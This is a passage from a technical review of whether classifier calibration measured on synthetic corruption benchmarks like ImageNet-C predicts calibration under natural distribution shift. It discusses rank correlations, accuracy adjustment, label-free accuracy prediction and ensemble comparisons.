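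| CIFAR-10-C | 10,000 × 75 | 10 | The same types, with milder constants | Scenes, labels, class frequencies |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs | Source, period, labelling instructions |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Style and texture | Kinds of object |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong | Kinds of object; unaltered photographs |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 (18,574 in shared classes) | 313 (113 shared with ImageNet) | Background, rotation, viewpoint | Objects centred and mostly unobstructed |
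| DomainNet | About 0.6 million | 345 | Style, class frequencies | List of classes |
| iWildCam | About 203,000 | 182 | Camera location, mix of species | Task and type of camera |
| FMoW | About 142,000 | 62 | Year, world region | Satellite view, list of classes |
| Camelyon17 | About 456,000 | 2 | Hospital | Tissue type, task |
| RxRx1 | About 126,000 | 1,139 | Experimental batch | Genetic treatments |

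## What it means for a calibration result to carry over

Suppose researchers test a classifier on ImageNet-C. Its ECE is 0.20, it is overconfident, its ECE rises with severity, and a deep ensemble turns out better calibrated than every other method they try, so they recommend the ensemble. A hospital about to install a new scanner could draw five predictions from this result:

| What carries over | Prediction for the new scanner | Observation that would refute it |
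|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | ECE is about 0.20 | ECE misses 0.20 by more than an agreed margin plus the estimation error |
| Direction | The classifier is overconfident | Signed ECE is clearly positive |
| Trend | ECE rises as the shift gets stronger | ECE stays level or falls from weaker natural shifts to stronger ones |
| Ranking of methods | Methods keep their order | Two methods swap places by more than chance explains |
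| Choice of remedy | The ensemble is the best option | Another method, or leaving the classifier alone, gives a clearly lower ECE |

The size claim requires the most detail. ImageNet-C gives a separate ECE for each corruption at each severity, so anyone who makes the claim has to say which corruption and severity the scanner's images resemble. They also have to say how large a difference between the benchmark ECE and the scanner ECE they would accept.

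A trend with severity is awkward to test on natural shifts because they have no severity setting. On CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that calibration error rises steadily with severity for every method tested. To look for the same trend in natural data, researchers need a substitute for severity, such as the number of years between the training and test images in FMoW. They could also use accuracy loss, but that makes the claim partly circular. If an overconfident classifier's confidence stayed the same, the gap between its confidence and accuracy would grow by exactly the accuracy it lost.

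A claim that one method is better calibrated than another must also specify the severity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained networks for satellite images under increasing cloud. For one of them, Prithvi-v2-300, ensembling changed ECE by −0.009 at severity 1, −0.026 at severity 3 and +0.027 at severity 5. The ensemble's advantage at severity 3 did not carry over to severity 5, even though the type of corruption was the same.

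### A worked reversal

Take two methods, A and B, with the same accuracy. The gap is the distance between mean confidence and accuracy.

| Test images | Accuracy | A: mean confidence | A: gap | B: mean confidence | B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Milder natural shift | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

B is better calibrated than A on the corrupted images but worse on the natural ones, so their ranking does not carry over. A is overconfident on both tests, so the direction of its error carries over, but the error is three quarters smaller on the natural images. B's error is of similar size on both tests, but its direction changes from overconfidence on the corrupted images to underconfidence on the natural ones.

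These gaps equal ECE only if, for each method and test, the difference between accuracy and confidence has the same sign in every bin. Otherwise opposite errors partly cancel in the gap, and ECE is larger. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove the general inequality:

$$\bigl|\,\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\,\bigr| \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE}$$

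If the assumption fails, the reversal can disappear. Suppose that on the natural images A gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.90 and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half 0.50 and gets 60% right. Its mean confidence is still 0.70 and its accuracy 0.65, but its ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. B, with an ECE of 0.13, would then have the lower ECE on both tests. Seligmann and colleagues found that the assumption usually holds. It is least safe when the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is small, as it is for A here.

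When the assumption holds, the less confident of two equally accurate methods has the lower ECE if and only if accuracy is below the midpoint of their mean confidences. On the corrupted images the midpoint is 0.65 and accuracy is 0.50, so B has the lower ECE. On the natural images the midpoint is 0.61 and accuracy is 0.65, so A does. This reversal doesn't depend on B being less confident on the images it classifies better. If natural accuracy were 0.70 and B's confidence had stayed at 0.60, A's gap would be zero and B's would be 0.10.

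So a method that only lowers confidence tends to improve calibration on severe shifts, where accuracy has fallen far below confidence, and to worsen it on mild ones. Tuning on corrupted images can cause the same problem. Lowering A's confidence by 0.20 would remove its gap on the corrupted images, but on the natural images it would bring confidence down to 0.50 and triple the gap, from 0.05 to 0.15.

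Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found real networks that overshoot in this way. They combined ensembles with Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of pictures, and their labels in the same proportion. Each technique lowers confidence and, used alone, improves calibration. Together they made networks underconfident on the ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images, and ECE got worse even though accuracy improved. On corrupted images, the networks moved back towards overconfidence as severity increased. To correct the underconfidence, Wen and colleagues applied Mixup only to classes on which the network was overconfident.

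Roschewitz and colleagues observed a related trade-off under natural shift. On five of their eight datasets, better calibration on shifted images often came with worse calibration on in-distribution images. So the best remedy for a hospital depends on how many of its images will come from the new scanner.

The rule does not cover every method. Ensembles also change accuracy, and the ensemble in *Beyond Accuracy* followed the opposite pattern, helping under light cloud and hurting under heavy cloud.

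It is also unclear why the ranking of A and B reversed, because the two tests differ in severity as well as in being synthetic or natural. To separate these explanations, a researcher could add a milder corruption on which accuracy is also 0.65. If A is better calibrated on it, as on the natural images, severity explains the reversal, and results from the milder corruption may carry over. If B is still better calibrated, something about the natural images matters beyond their difficulty.

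### Comparing the order of many methods

With more than two methods, researchers usually summarise how well two rankings agree with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the methods from lowest to highest ECE on each test. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between method *i*'s two ranks and *n* is the number of methods, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

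The result is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Here are five invented methods, with ECE first and rank in brackets:

| Method | Corrupted images | Natural shift 1 | Natural shift 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.08 (1) | 0.09 (2) | 0.03 (1) |
| Q | 0.10 (2) | 0.04 (1) | 0.09 (5) |
| R | 0.12 (3) | 0.10 (3) | 0.08 (4) |
| S | 0.15 (4) | 0.12 (4) | 0.07 (3) |
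| T | 0.20 (5) | 0.15 (5) | 0.05 (2) |

On natural shift 1, only P and Q swap places. The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. But choosing P because it had the lowest ECE on corrupted images gives an ECE of 0.09, when Q would give 0.04. On natural shift 2, the squared differences sum to 20 and ρ is 0, yet P still has the lowest ECE. So the ranking can carry over almost intact when the choice of method does not, and vice versa. A study that recommends a method based on corruption tests should report how far that method's ECE is above the lowest available under natural shift, which is 0.05 in the first case and 0 in the second.

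Small samples are also a problem here. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, five give a ρ of 0.90 or more, so two unrelated tests would agree that well by chance about 4% of the time. With four methods, only a perfect match between the two rankings is that unlikely.

Pooling results from several datasets causes a different error. If one dataset is hard and another easy, every method will have a high ECE on both tests for the hard dataset and a low ECE on both for the easy one. The pooled correlation is then positive even if the order of methods within each dataset is random. Computing ρ separately for each dataset and averaging the values avoids this.

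### Why accuracy needs adjusting for

A high rank correlation may mostly reflect accuracy rather than calibration. For example, two networks might both be overconfident in every bin, with an average confidence of 0.90 in their right answers and 0.70 in their wrong ones. If the first is right 60% of the time, its mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.82 and its ECE is 0.22. If the second is right 80% of the time, its mean confidence is 0.86 and its ECE is 0.06. The second network has a lower ECE because it makes fewer mistakes, although its average confidence in them is the same.

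Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, derive the general formula. If the two networks have accuracies *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, and both have mean confidence *μ*<sub>right</sub> on right answers and *μ*<sub>wrong</sub> on wrong ones, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}_1 - \mathrm{ECE}_2 = (a_2 - a_1)(1 - \mu_{\text{right}} + \mu_{\text{wrong}})$$

In the example, this is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. In 40 comparisons between a stronger and a weaker language model, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE.

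Differences in accuracy can also make two shift tests agree. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet almost perfectly predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 for networks trained without special robustness measures. If the more accurate networks stay more accurate on both corrupted and natural images, they will tend to have lower ECE on both, so the ECE rankings will match even if nothing about the networks' confidence carries over.

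The usual correction is to regress out in-distribution accuracy. For each shifted test, the researcher fits the straight line that best predicts ECE from in-distribution accuracy. Each network's residual is its actual ECE minus the prediction, so a negative residual means that the network is better calibrated than its accuracy would suggest. The researcher then correlates the two sets of residuals. Here is an invented case with four networks:

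| In-distribution accuracy | ECE, corrupted | ECE, natural | Residual, corrupted | Residual, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.195 | 0.165 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.105 | +0.015 | −0.015 |
| 0.80 | 0.105 | 0.095 | −0.015 | +0.015 |
| 0.85 | 0.085 | 0.035 | +0.005 | −0.005 |

ρ is 1 before adjustment and −1 after it. The corruption test ranked the networks correctly, but so would their accuracy on ordinary images, which takes no extra work to measure. Anyone using the corruption test to choose among networks of equal accuracy would pick the wrong one.

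Taori and colleagues used this approach for accuracy under shift. In their example, one model drops from 0.80 to 0.75 and another from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is more accurate on the shifted images but loses far more accuracy. They therefore define effective robustness as accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that a fitted trend predicts from the standard test. Among models not used to fit the trend, effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24. This is a reason to check calibration, but it is a result about accuracy. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) used a variant that adjusts only the natural-shift score.

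Whether to adjust for accuracy depends on the question. A hospital choosing among finished networks only needs to know whether the network that ranks best under corruption is a good choice, and it can judge that from the raw correlation. Adjustment matters for the claim that corruption tests measure something about calibration that ordinary accuracy does not. It is unnecessary when the methods have the same accuracy, as when researchers compare several forms of post-hoc calibration on one network and none of them changes the predicted class.

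Yang and colleagues control for accuracy differently, by reweighting the more accurate model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the weaker model's, then recomputing ECE. In some settings, this reversed which model had the lower ECE in more than half of their comparisons between small and large models. But the method can penalise good calibration. Suppose a model always has confidence 0.80 and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Reweighting its answers to an accuracy of 0.60 leaves its confidence at 0.80 and raises its ECE to 0.20. A weaker model that always has confidence 0.60 and is right 60% of the time keeps its ECE of zero and now appears better calibrated, although both models were perfectly calibrated before the reweighting. Some of the reversals may therefore come from the reweighting itself.

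### Reversals within one study and across studies

The strongest evidence that a ranking fails to carry over is a controlled reversal, in which the same trained networks, scored in the same way, rank in the opposite order on the two kinds of test. Researchers can make this comparison with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R if both tests use the same classes and the same softmax. For a WILDS dataset, they can create the synthetic test by applying the ImageNet-C formulas to the dataset's in-distribution test images.

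Even then, the reversal may be noise. One way to check is a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws images at random from each test set, with repeats allowed, scores both methods on the same draw, and counts how often the reversal reappears. This accounts for chance in the choice of images but not in training. If the study trained only one network per method, the reversal may hold for those two networks but not for others trained the same way.

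A cross-study reversal is weaker evidence. One paper finds that A beats B on CIFAR-10-C, another finds that B beats A on hospital images, and a reader puts the difference down to the images. The same goes for setting results from the benchmark on diabetic eye disease against results from CIFAR-10-C, since the trained networks necessarily differ too. Several other things can produce the disagreement:

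- **Architecture and pretraining.** Ovadia and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, while Seligmann and colleagues started from pretrained networks on most of their WILDS tasks. Wenzel and colleagues warn that differences in pretraining can confound comparisons between architectures even when the later fine-tuning is identical.
- **Tuning.** A method's own developers may spend more effort on its settings than on those of its rivals. Seligmann and colleagues give little weight to competition results for a similar reason, because entrants tune and modify their methods heavily for one task.
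- **Ensemble size.** Wen and colleagues average 4 networks in a deep ensemble but 20 passes in Monte Carlo dropout. Roschewitz and colleagues build ensembles of three, drawn at random from networks they had already trained. Labels such as "ensemble" and "dropout" hide these choices.
- **Extra data.** One calibrator that Roschewitz and colleagues tested uses additional pictures unrelated to the task. When they gave the other calibrators the same pictures, the differences between calibrators were no longer statistically significant.

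Random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training images, can produce a reversal on their own. Suppose A's true average ECE is 0.01 lower than B's on every kind of image, and ECE varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. A study that trains each method once will put them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. Two such studies, one on corruptions and one on natural images, will then disagree about 36% of the time, even though the type of shift doesn't change the true difference between the methods. With five runs per method in each study, they would still disagree about 11% of the time.

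## Does calibration on corrupted images predict calibration under natural shift?

In 2022, Wenzel and colleagues published what is probably the largest controlled test of this question. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and scored each on ordinary, corrupted and naturally shifted images. ECE on corrupted images predicted ECE under natural shift better than in-distribution ECE did, and labelled images from other natural sources were better predictors still.

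### The same networks on both kinds of image

Wenzel and colleagues took nine architectures already trained to classify ImageNet, such as ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer, and fine-tuned them (trained them further on a new task) on 36 datasets. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the number of pictures and the use of augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). They also compared retraining the whole network with retraining only its last layer.

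The 36 datasets belong to ten tasks. Datasets in the same task share their classes but come from different sources. To test natural shift, a network is fine-tuned on one dataset and evaluated on another from the same task, which gives 172 pairs of datasets. The last two columns show the average error rate of ResNet-50.

| Task | What differs between datasets | Pairs | Error, in-distribution | Error, natural shift |
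|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style: photo, painting, cartoon, sketch | 12 | 5% | 50% |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 12 | 14% | 33% |
| DomainNet | Style | 30 | 36% | 75% |
| OfficeHome | Style, including product pictures | 12 | 18% | 43% |
| SVIRO | Car model, in simulated interiors | 90 | 3% | 24% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife camera | 12 | 18% | 70% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1 | 4% | 20% |
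| FMoW | Year | 1 | 51% | 58% |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife camera | 1 | 31% | 33% |
| RxRx1 | Experimental batch | 1 | 89% | 93% |

More than half of the pairs come from SVIRO. Its images are computer-generated, so the shift is natural only in that nobody corrupted them afterwards. To stop SVIRO from dominating the results, Wenzel and colleagues averaged within each task and then weighted the ten tasks equally.

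For the corrupted test, they applied 17 types of corruption at five severities to the test images of the dataset each network had trained on. They then computed a rank correlation between the networks' scores on the two tests for each pair of datasets.

### Why corrupted ECE beats in-distribution ECE

Wenzel and colleagues tested how well each metric's in-distribution value predicts its value under natural shift. ECE was the least predictive of the metrics they tried, which included classification error and negative log-likelihood. For most metrics, using corrupted test images instead of ordinary ones made little difference to the prediction. The exception was ECE, which they call "significantly more informative" when measured on corrupted images, though they describe no significance test for that comparison.

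A likely reason is that networks can't differ much in overconfidence on in-distribution tests. Mean confidence can't exceed 1, so a network's overconfidence can't exceed its error rate. ResNet-50 gets 5% of PACS pictures wrong in-distribution, so it can be overconfident by at most 5 percentage points. Under natural shift it gets half wrong and could be overconfident by 50 points. Two networks can therefore be almost equally overconfident on familiar pictures but differ widely on unfamiliar ones. Corrupted images cause more errors, so they can reveal more of this difference. Noise in the ECE estimates also matters less when the gaps are large.

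Accuracy may explain part of the agreement, as in any comparison of ECE rankings. In this study, error on corrupted images and error under natural shift have an average rank correlation of 0.44. Wenzel and colleagues adjusted for in-distribution accuracy when predicting natural-shift error, but not when predicting natural-shift ECE. It is therefore still unclear how much of corrupted ECE's advantage comes from confidence and how much from accuracy.

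Their factor analysis gives some reason to think that accuracy isn't the whole story. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that account for many measured ones. The researchers had 16 metrics for each network that they had fine-tuned on a full dataset: six in-distribution, four on corrupted images and six under natural shift. The method approximates each metric *c<sub>i</sub>*, after rescaling, as a weighted sum of *k* factors:

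$$c_i \approx \lambda_{i1} f_1 + \lambda_{i2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{ik} f_k$$

The weights *λ*, called loadings, lie between −1 and 1, and a loading near zero means that the factor has little to do with the metric. Wenzel and colleagues kept four factors:

- **Error:** classification error, negative log-likelihood and error on deliberately manipulated images, along with the corrupted versions of the first two.
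- **Natural shift:** almost every metric measured under natural shift, and no others.
- **Calibration:** ECE.
- **Invariance:** a measure of how much the network's predictions differ between two automatically chosen groups of images.

The researchers conclude that ECE is largely independent of classification error because it has its own factor. This counts against the accuracy explanation. But metrics measured on corrupted images barely load on the natural-shift factor, which the researchers take as a sign that corruptions don't fully mimic real shifts.

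The second conclusion needs more care because the factor analysis puts networks from all the training datasets into one table. ResNet-50's error rises by 52 points on Terra Incognita and by less than 2 on iWildCam. A difference like that shifts all of a task's natural-shift metrics together without changing the in-distribution and corrupted ones. Part of the natural-shift factor may therefore reflect how far apart the datasets in each task are, which is unrelated to whether corruptions rank networks correctly. The rank correlations avoid this problem because they compare networks only within a pair of datasets.

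Results also differ a lot between tasks. On Terra Incognita, the networks with better in-distribution calibration were much more accurate under natural shift, while on FMoW they were much less accurate. These correlations link calibration to accuracy, so they don't show how well in-distribution ECE predicts ECE under shift on either task. But an average over ten tasks can hide opposite results like these, which matters to a hospital that has only one task.

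Wenzel and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so some of the differences between networks come from random seeds. The architectures all date from 2022 or earlier, and all the networks had been trained on ImageNet. The networks differ in architecture and training settings, so the result supports using corrupted ECE to choose among ordinary networks, but the study doesn't test whether ensembles or temperature scaling keep their rank.

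The invariance measure, which uses in-distribution images and no corrupted ones, seemed to be a good proxy for calibration under natural shift, although it did not predict accuracy there. To compute it, the researchers split the test set into two groups chosen to make the network behave as differently as possible, then measured how much its predictions differed between them.

### Accuracy on corrupted images adds little

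For accuracy, corrupted images look useful until one adjusts for in-distribution accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues report these average rank correlations:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| In-distribution error with natural-shift error | 0.49 |
| Corrupted error with natural-shift error | 0.44 |
| Corrupted error with in-distribution error | 0.68 |
| Corrupted error with natural-shift error, after adjusting for in-distribution error | 0.01 |

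Accuracy on corrupted images predicts accuracy under natural shift slightly less well than accuracy on ordinary test images does, and after adjustment almost no relationship remains. Someone choosing a network for its accuracy under natural shift would, on average, gain nothing by corrupting the test images.

Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020 with 204 ImageNet classifiers and 213 test conditions. They tested 20 types of corruption, 18 of them in two versions, for a total of 38. One version used the image files published as ImageNet-C, and the other used new images made with their own code, without the published files' extra JPEG compression. The table shows some of their correlations between effective robustness (accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts) on the published files and on natural shifts. The last row gives the average over all corruptions.

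| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Saturate | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Glass blur | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
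| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Impulse noise | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Brightness and saturation have the highest correlations with ImageNetV2, followed by two of the blurs. Noise has almost no correlation with it. Corruptions are most predictive on video frames, perhaps because real video often contains blur and compression. No corruption predicts robustness on ImageNet-A.

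The correlations depend heavily on how the researchers made the images, so they are weak grounds for keeping only brightness, saturation and blur. For Gaussian blur and ObjectNet, the correlation is 0.40 with the published files and −0.07 with the images from the researchers' own code. For brightness, it falls from 0.48 to 0.11. Changing the software can remove most of a correlation, so the type of corruption can't be its only cause. Many of the classifiers are also variants of the same few networks, so there are fewer independent data points than classifiers.

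Training on the better-correlated corruptions doesn't make models robust either. Taori and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on images with altered brightness and another on images with altered saturation. The models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.28 and −0.27 percentage points, respectively, compared with −0.36 for a baseline ResNet-50, a gain of less than a tenth of a point.

These results concern accuracy and don't settle the question for calibration. Equally accurate networks can differ in overconfidence, and corrupted images might still show which are more overconfident. But if accuracy on corrupted images predicts accuracy under natural shift little better than ordinary accuracy does, any extra information that corrupted ECE provides about natural-shift ECE must come from the networks' confidence.

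Training methods that help on corrupted images can still help under natural shift. Wenzel and colleagues compared networks fine-tuned with and without RandAugment and AugMix, which randomly distort the training images. On full datasets, this augmentation cut error by 6.6 percentage points on corrupted images and 2.0 under natural shift. It cut ECE by 2.5 points under natural shift but only 0.4 in-distribution, so the calibration gain would be easy to miss on ordinary test images.

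### From lost confidence to lost accuracy

A different kind of transfer starts from the fact that a network's confidence on new images can be measured without labels. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tried to predict a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled images from how far its confidence falls. They call the fall the difference of confidences (DoC):

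$$\mathrm{DoC} = \text{mean confidence}_{\text{in-distribution}} - \text{mean confidence}_{\text{new images}}$$

They then used corrupted images, for which the labels are known, to fit a straight line *R* that turns a fall in confidence into a fall in accuracy:

$$\text{predicted accuracy}_{\text{new}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{in-distribution}} - R(\mathrm{DoC})$$

Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.76 and a mean confidence of 0.80 on ordinary images. On corrupted images, it loses 1.4 points of accuracy for every point of confidence. On new images from another source, its mean confidence is 0.65. Confidence has fallen by 0.15, so the predicted fall in accuracy is 0.21 and the predicted accuracy is 0.55. The network is therefore probably overconfident by about 0.10 on the new images.

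The last step also makes this a test of calibration. Signed ECE is accuracy minus mean confidence, and the mean confidence is known exactly. If the predicted accuracy is off by 0.05, the predicted signed ECE is therefore off by 0.05 too.

Guillory and colleagues tested the method on 12 ImageNet networks and six natural test sets, including ImageNet-R, video frames, sketches and versions of ImageNetV2. They compared it with several alternatives, including the Fréchet distance, which measures how much the mean and spread of a network's internal features differ between two sets of images. The table gives the average absolute error in predicted accuracy.

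| Method | Uses corruptions to fit a line? | Natural shifts | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy doesn't fall | No | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Use mean confidence as predicted accuracy | No | 0.092 | 0.076 |
| Subtract the fall in confidence from the old accuracy | No | 0.072 | Below 0.076 |
| DoC with a fitted line | Yes | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| Fréchet distance with a fitted line | Yes | Above 0.092 | 0.039 |

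The second row amounts to assuming that the network is perfectly calibrated, so its error of 0.092 is the average size of the signed ECE on natural images. The fitted line reduces the error to 0.050. About half of this improvement doesn't depend on corruptions, because just subtracting the fall in confidence reduces the error to 0.072. The slope learned from corruptions accounts for the remaining 0.022, though the margins of error overlap slightly (0.072 ± 0.016 and 0.050 ± 0.010).

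On both corrupted and naturally shifted images, then, networks lose accuracy faster than confidence, and at a roughly similar rate. This is a much weaker result than ECE being equal on ImageNet-C and on photographs from a new source. Using it to predict calibration also requires images from the new source, though not their labels. Predictions with an average error of 5 points are accurate enough to identify a badly overconfident network, but not to choose between two methods whose ECEs differ by 1 or 2 points.

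Corruption tests can miss a method's failure under natural shift. The Fréchet distance was as accurate as DoC on corruptions held out of the fitting, but on natural shifts it was worse than using mean confidence with no fitting. Tests on corruptions alone would have given no reason to prefer DoC.

DoC made the predictions worse for a network trained with both AugMix and another augmentation, DeepAugment, and it helped much less than usual for a network trained with AugMix alone. Guillory and colleagues suggest that fitting on corrupted images may make predictions worse for networks designed to resist corruption. This is plausible because such a network has been trained on distorted images, so its behaviour on them is a poor guide to its behaviour on kinds of images it wasn't trained on. Networks trained for corruption robustness are also the ones that researchers most often test on corruption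 suites.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, tested DoC and nine other ways of predicting performance without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted test sets. Yu and colleagues measured whether a method correctly ranks the models by accuracy within one test set, whereas Guillory and colleagues measured how many points a prediction misses by. The table shows rank correlations for DoC and for average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. It then uses the share of new images above the same threshold as the predicted accuracy.

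| Test set | Type of shift | DoC | ATC | Methods above 0.7, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.88 | 0.95 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.56 | 0.93 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.45 | 0.62 | 2 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.74 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs | 0.96 | 0.99 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation, viewpoint | 0.64 | 0.79 | 5 |
| ImageNet-R | Style | 0.34 | 0.74 | 4 |
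| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0 |
| FMoW | Year, region | 0.17 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | −0.51 | 0.30 | 2 |
| RxRx1 | Experimental batch | −0.74 | 0.98 | 6 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Worst-performing patient group | −0.75 | 0.05 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts, though their results only partly support this. The success on corruptions comes mainly from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Only four of the ten methods pass 0.7 on ImageNet-C, fewer than on ObjectNet, and only two do on TinyImageNet-C. Nine pass on NICO++, where the objects appear against new natural backgrounds. The small CIFAR images seem to be at least as unusual as the corruptions.

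The negative values for DoC are less damaging than they look. As Yu and colleagues describe it, their DoC score includes only the change in confidence, while Guillory and colleagues also include the model's original accuracy. A more accurate model has more accuracy to lose. On RxRx1, the most accurate of the nine architectures that Wenzel and colleagues tested lost 2.9 points of accuracy under natural shift, while the least accurate lost 0.2. Ranking models by how little they lose can therefore put the least accurate ones first. ATC takes the original accuracy into account, and its correlation on RxRx1 is 0.98.

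The poor results on Camelyon17 and CheXpert are harder to dismiss, because ATC also does badly on them. Both are medical tasks in which the test images come from another hospital or from the patients on whom models perform worst. On these tasks, models' confidence is a poor guide to which of them is more accurate, and fitting a line on corrupted images can't correct that.

Pretraining also matters. On PACS, ATC and two other methods ranked models better when the models started from CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, than when they started from ordinary supervised training. Yu and colleagues suggest that the CLIP-based models are less overconfident to begin with. Results from networks of 2021 and 2022 may therefore understate how useful confidence is in newer ones.

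### Natural images as the predictor

If labelled images from several sources are available, they make a better test than corruptions. Wenzel and colleagues held out some natural datasets and used them to predict calibration on another. For a network trained on photographs and tested on sketches in PACS, for example, they averaged its ECE on paintings and cartoons. Held-out ECE predicted ECE on the target dataset better than either in-distribution or corrupted ECE did. Held-out data were also the best predictor for every other metric, and they still helped predict accuracy after adjustment for in-distribution accuracy. The researchers advise against using corruptions as a substitute for held-out natural data.

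The advantage may be smaller in practice. The four WILDS tasks have only one natural-shift test set each, so they have no held-out data, and the result comes from the other six tasks. Those include drawing styles and simulated cars, and only Terra Incognita, which uses wildlife cameras, closely resembles a deployment. The held-out datasets also come from the same family as the target. Eight car models are a good guide to a ninth, but two known hospitals may not be as good a guide to a third that uses a different stain and scanner.

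Guillory and colleagues found the same advantage on ImageNet-A, a more distant target made up of images chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Their networks' mean confidence differed from their accuracy by 0.476 on average. A line fitted on corruptions reduced this error to 0.389, and a line fitted on other natural shifts reduced it to 0.293. Both errors are still far too large for practical use, but fitting on natural shifts removed about twice as much of the original error as fitting on corruptions.

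Natural images from an unrelated task are much less useful. Wenzel and colleagues checked whether a network's accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and similar datasets, measured before fine-tuning, predicts its accuracy under shift on the new task. It was little more informative than accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. A hospital with enough labelled images from one other hospital should therefore learn more from those than from the natural-shift versions of ImageNet.

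## Ensembles and Bayesian methods: rankings on corruptions and on natural shifts

The usual advice to use deep ensembles under distribution shift comes largely from tests on corrupted images. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared seven methods on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and ensembles performed best overall. Later studies made similar comparisons on retinal photographs, wildlife pictures and satellite images. Ensembles usually beat single networks there too, but the detailed ranking of methods often differed.

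### Seven methods on 80 corrupted test sets

Ovadia and colleagues used a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They compared an ordinary network, temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference. They also tested two variants that need less computation because they apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. They applied 16 types of corruption to the test images at five severities each, which makes 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

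The table gives the quartiles of ECE over those 80 versions. The upper quartile reflects the corruptions on which a method is worst calibrated.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
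| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Ensembles lead because of their results on the harder corruptions. Their ECE at the upper quartile is well below that of every other method on both datasets. At the lower quartile, dropout is slightly ahead of ensembles on both datasets, and temperature scaling and variational inference are also ahead on CIFAR-10. Dropout's median ECE on CIFAR-10 is lower than that of ensembles by 0.003. A reader who expects only mild shifts could therefore use the same table to recommend a different method.

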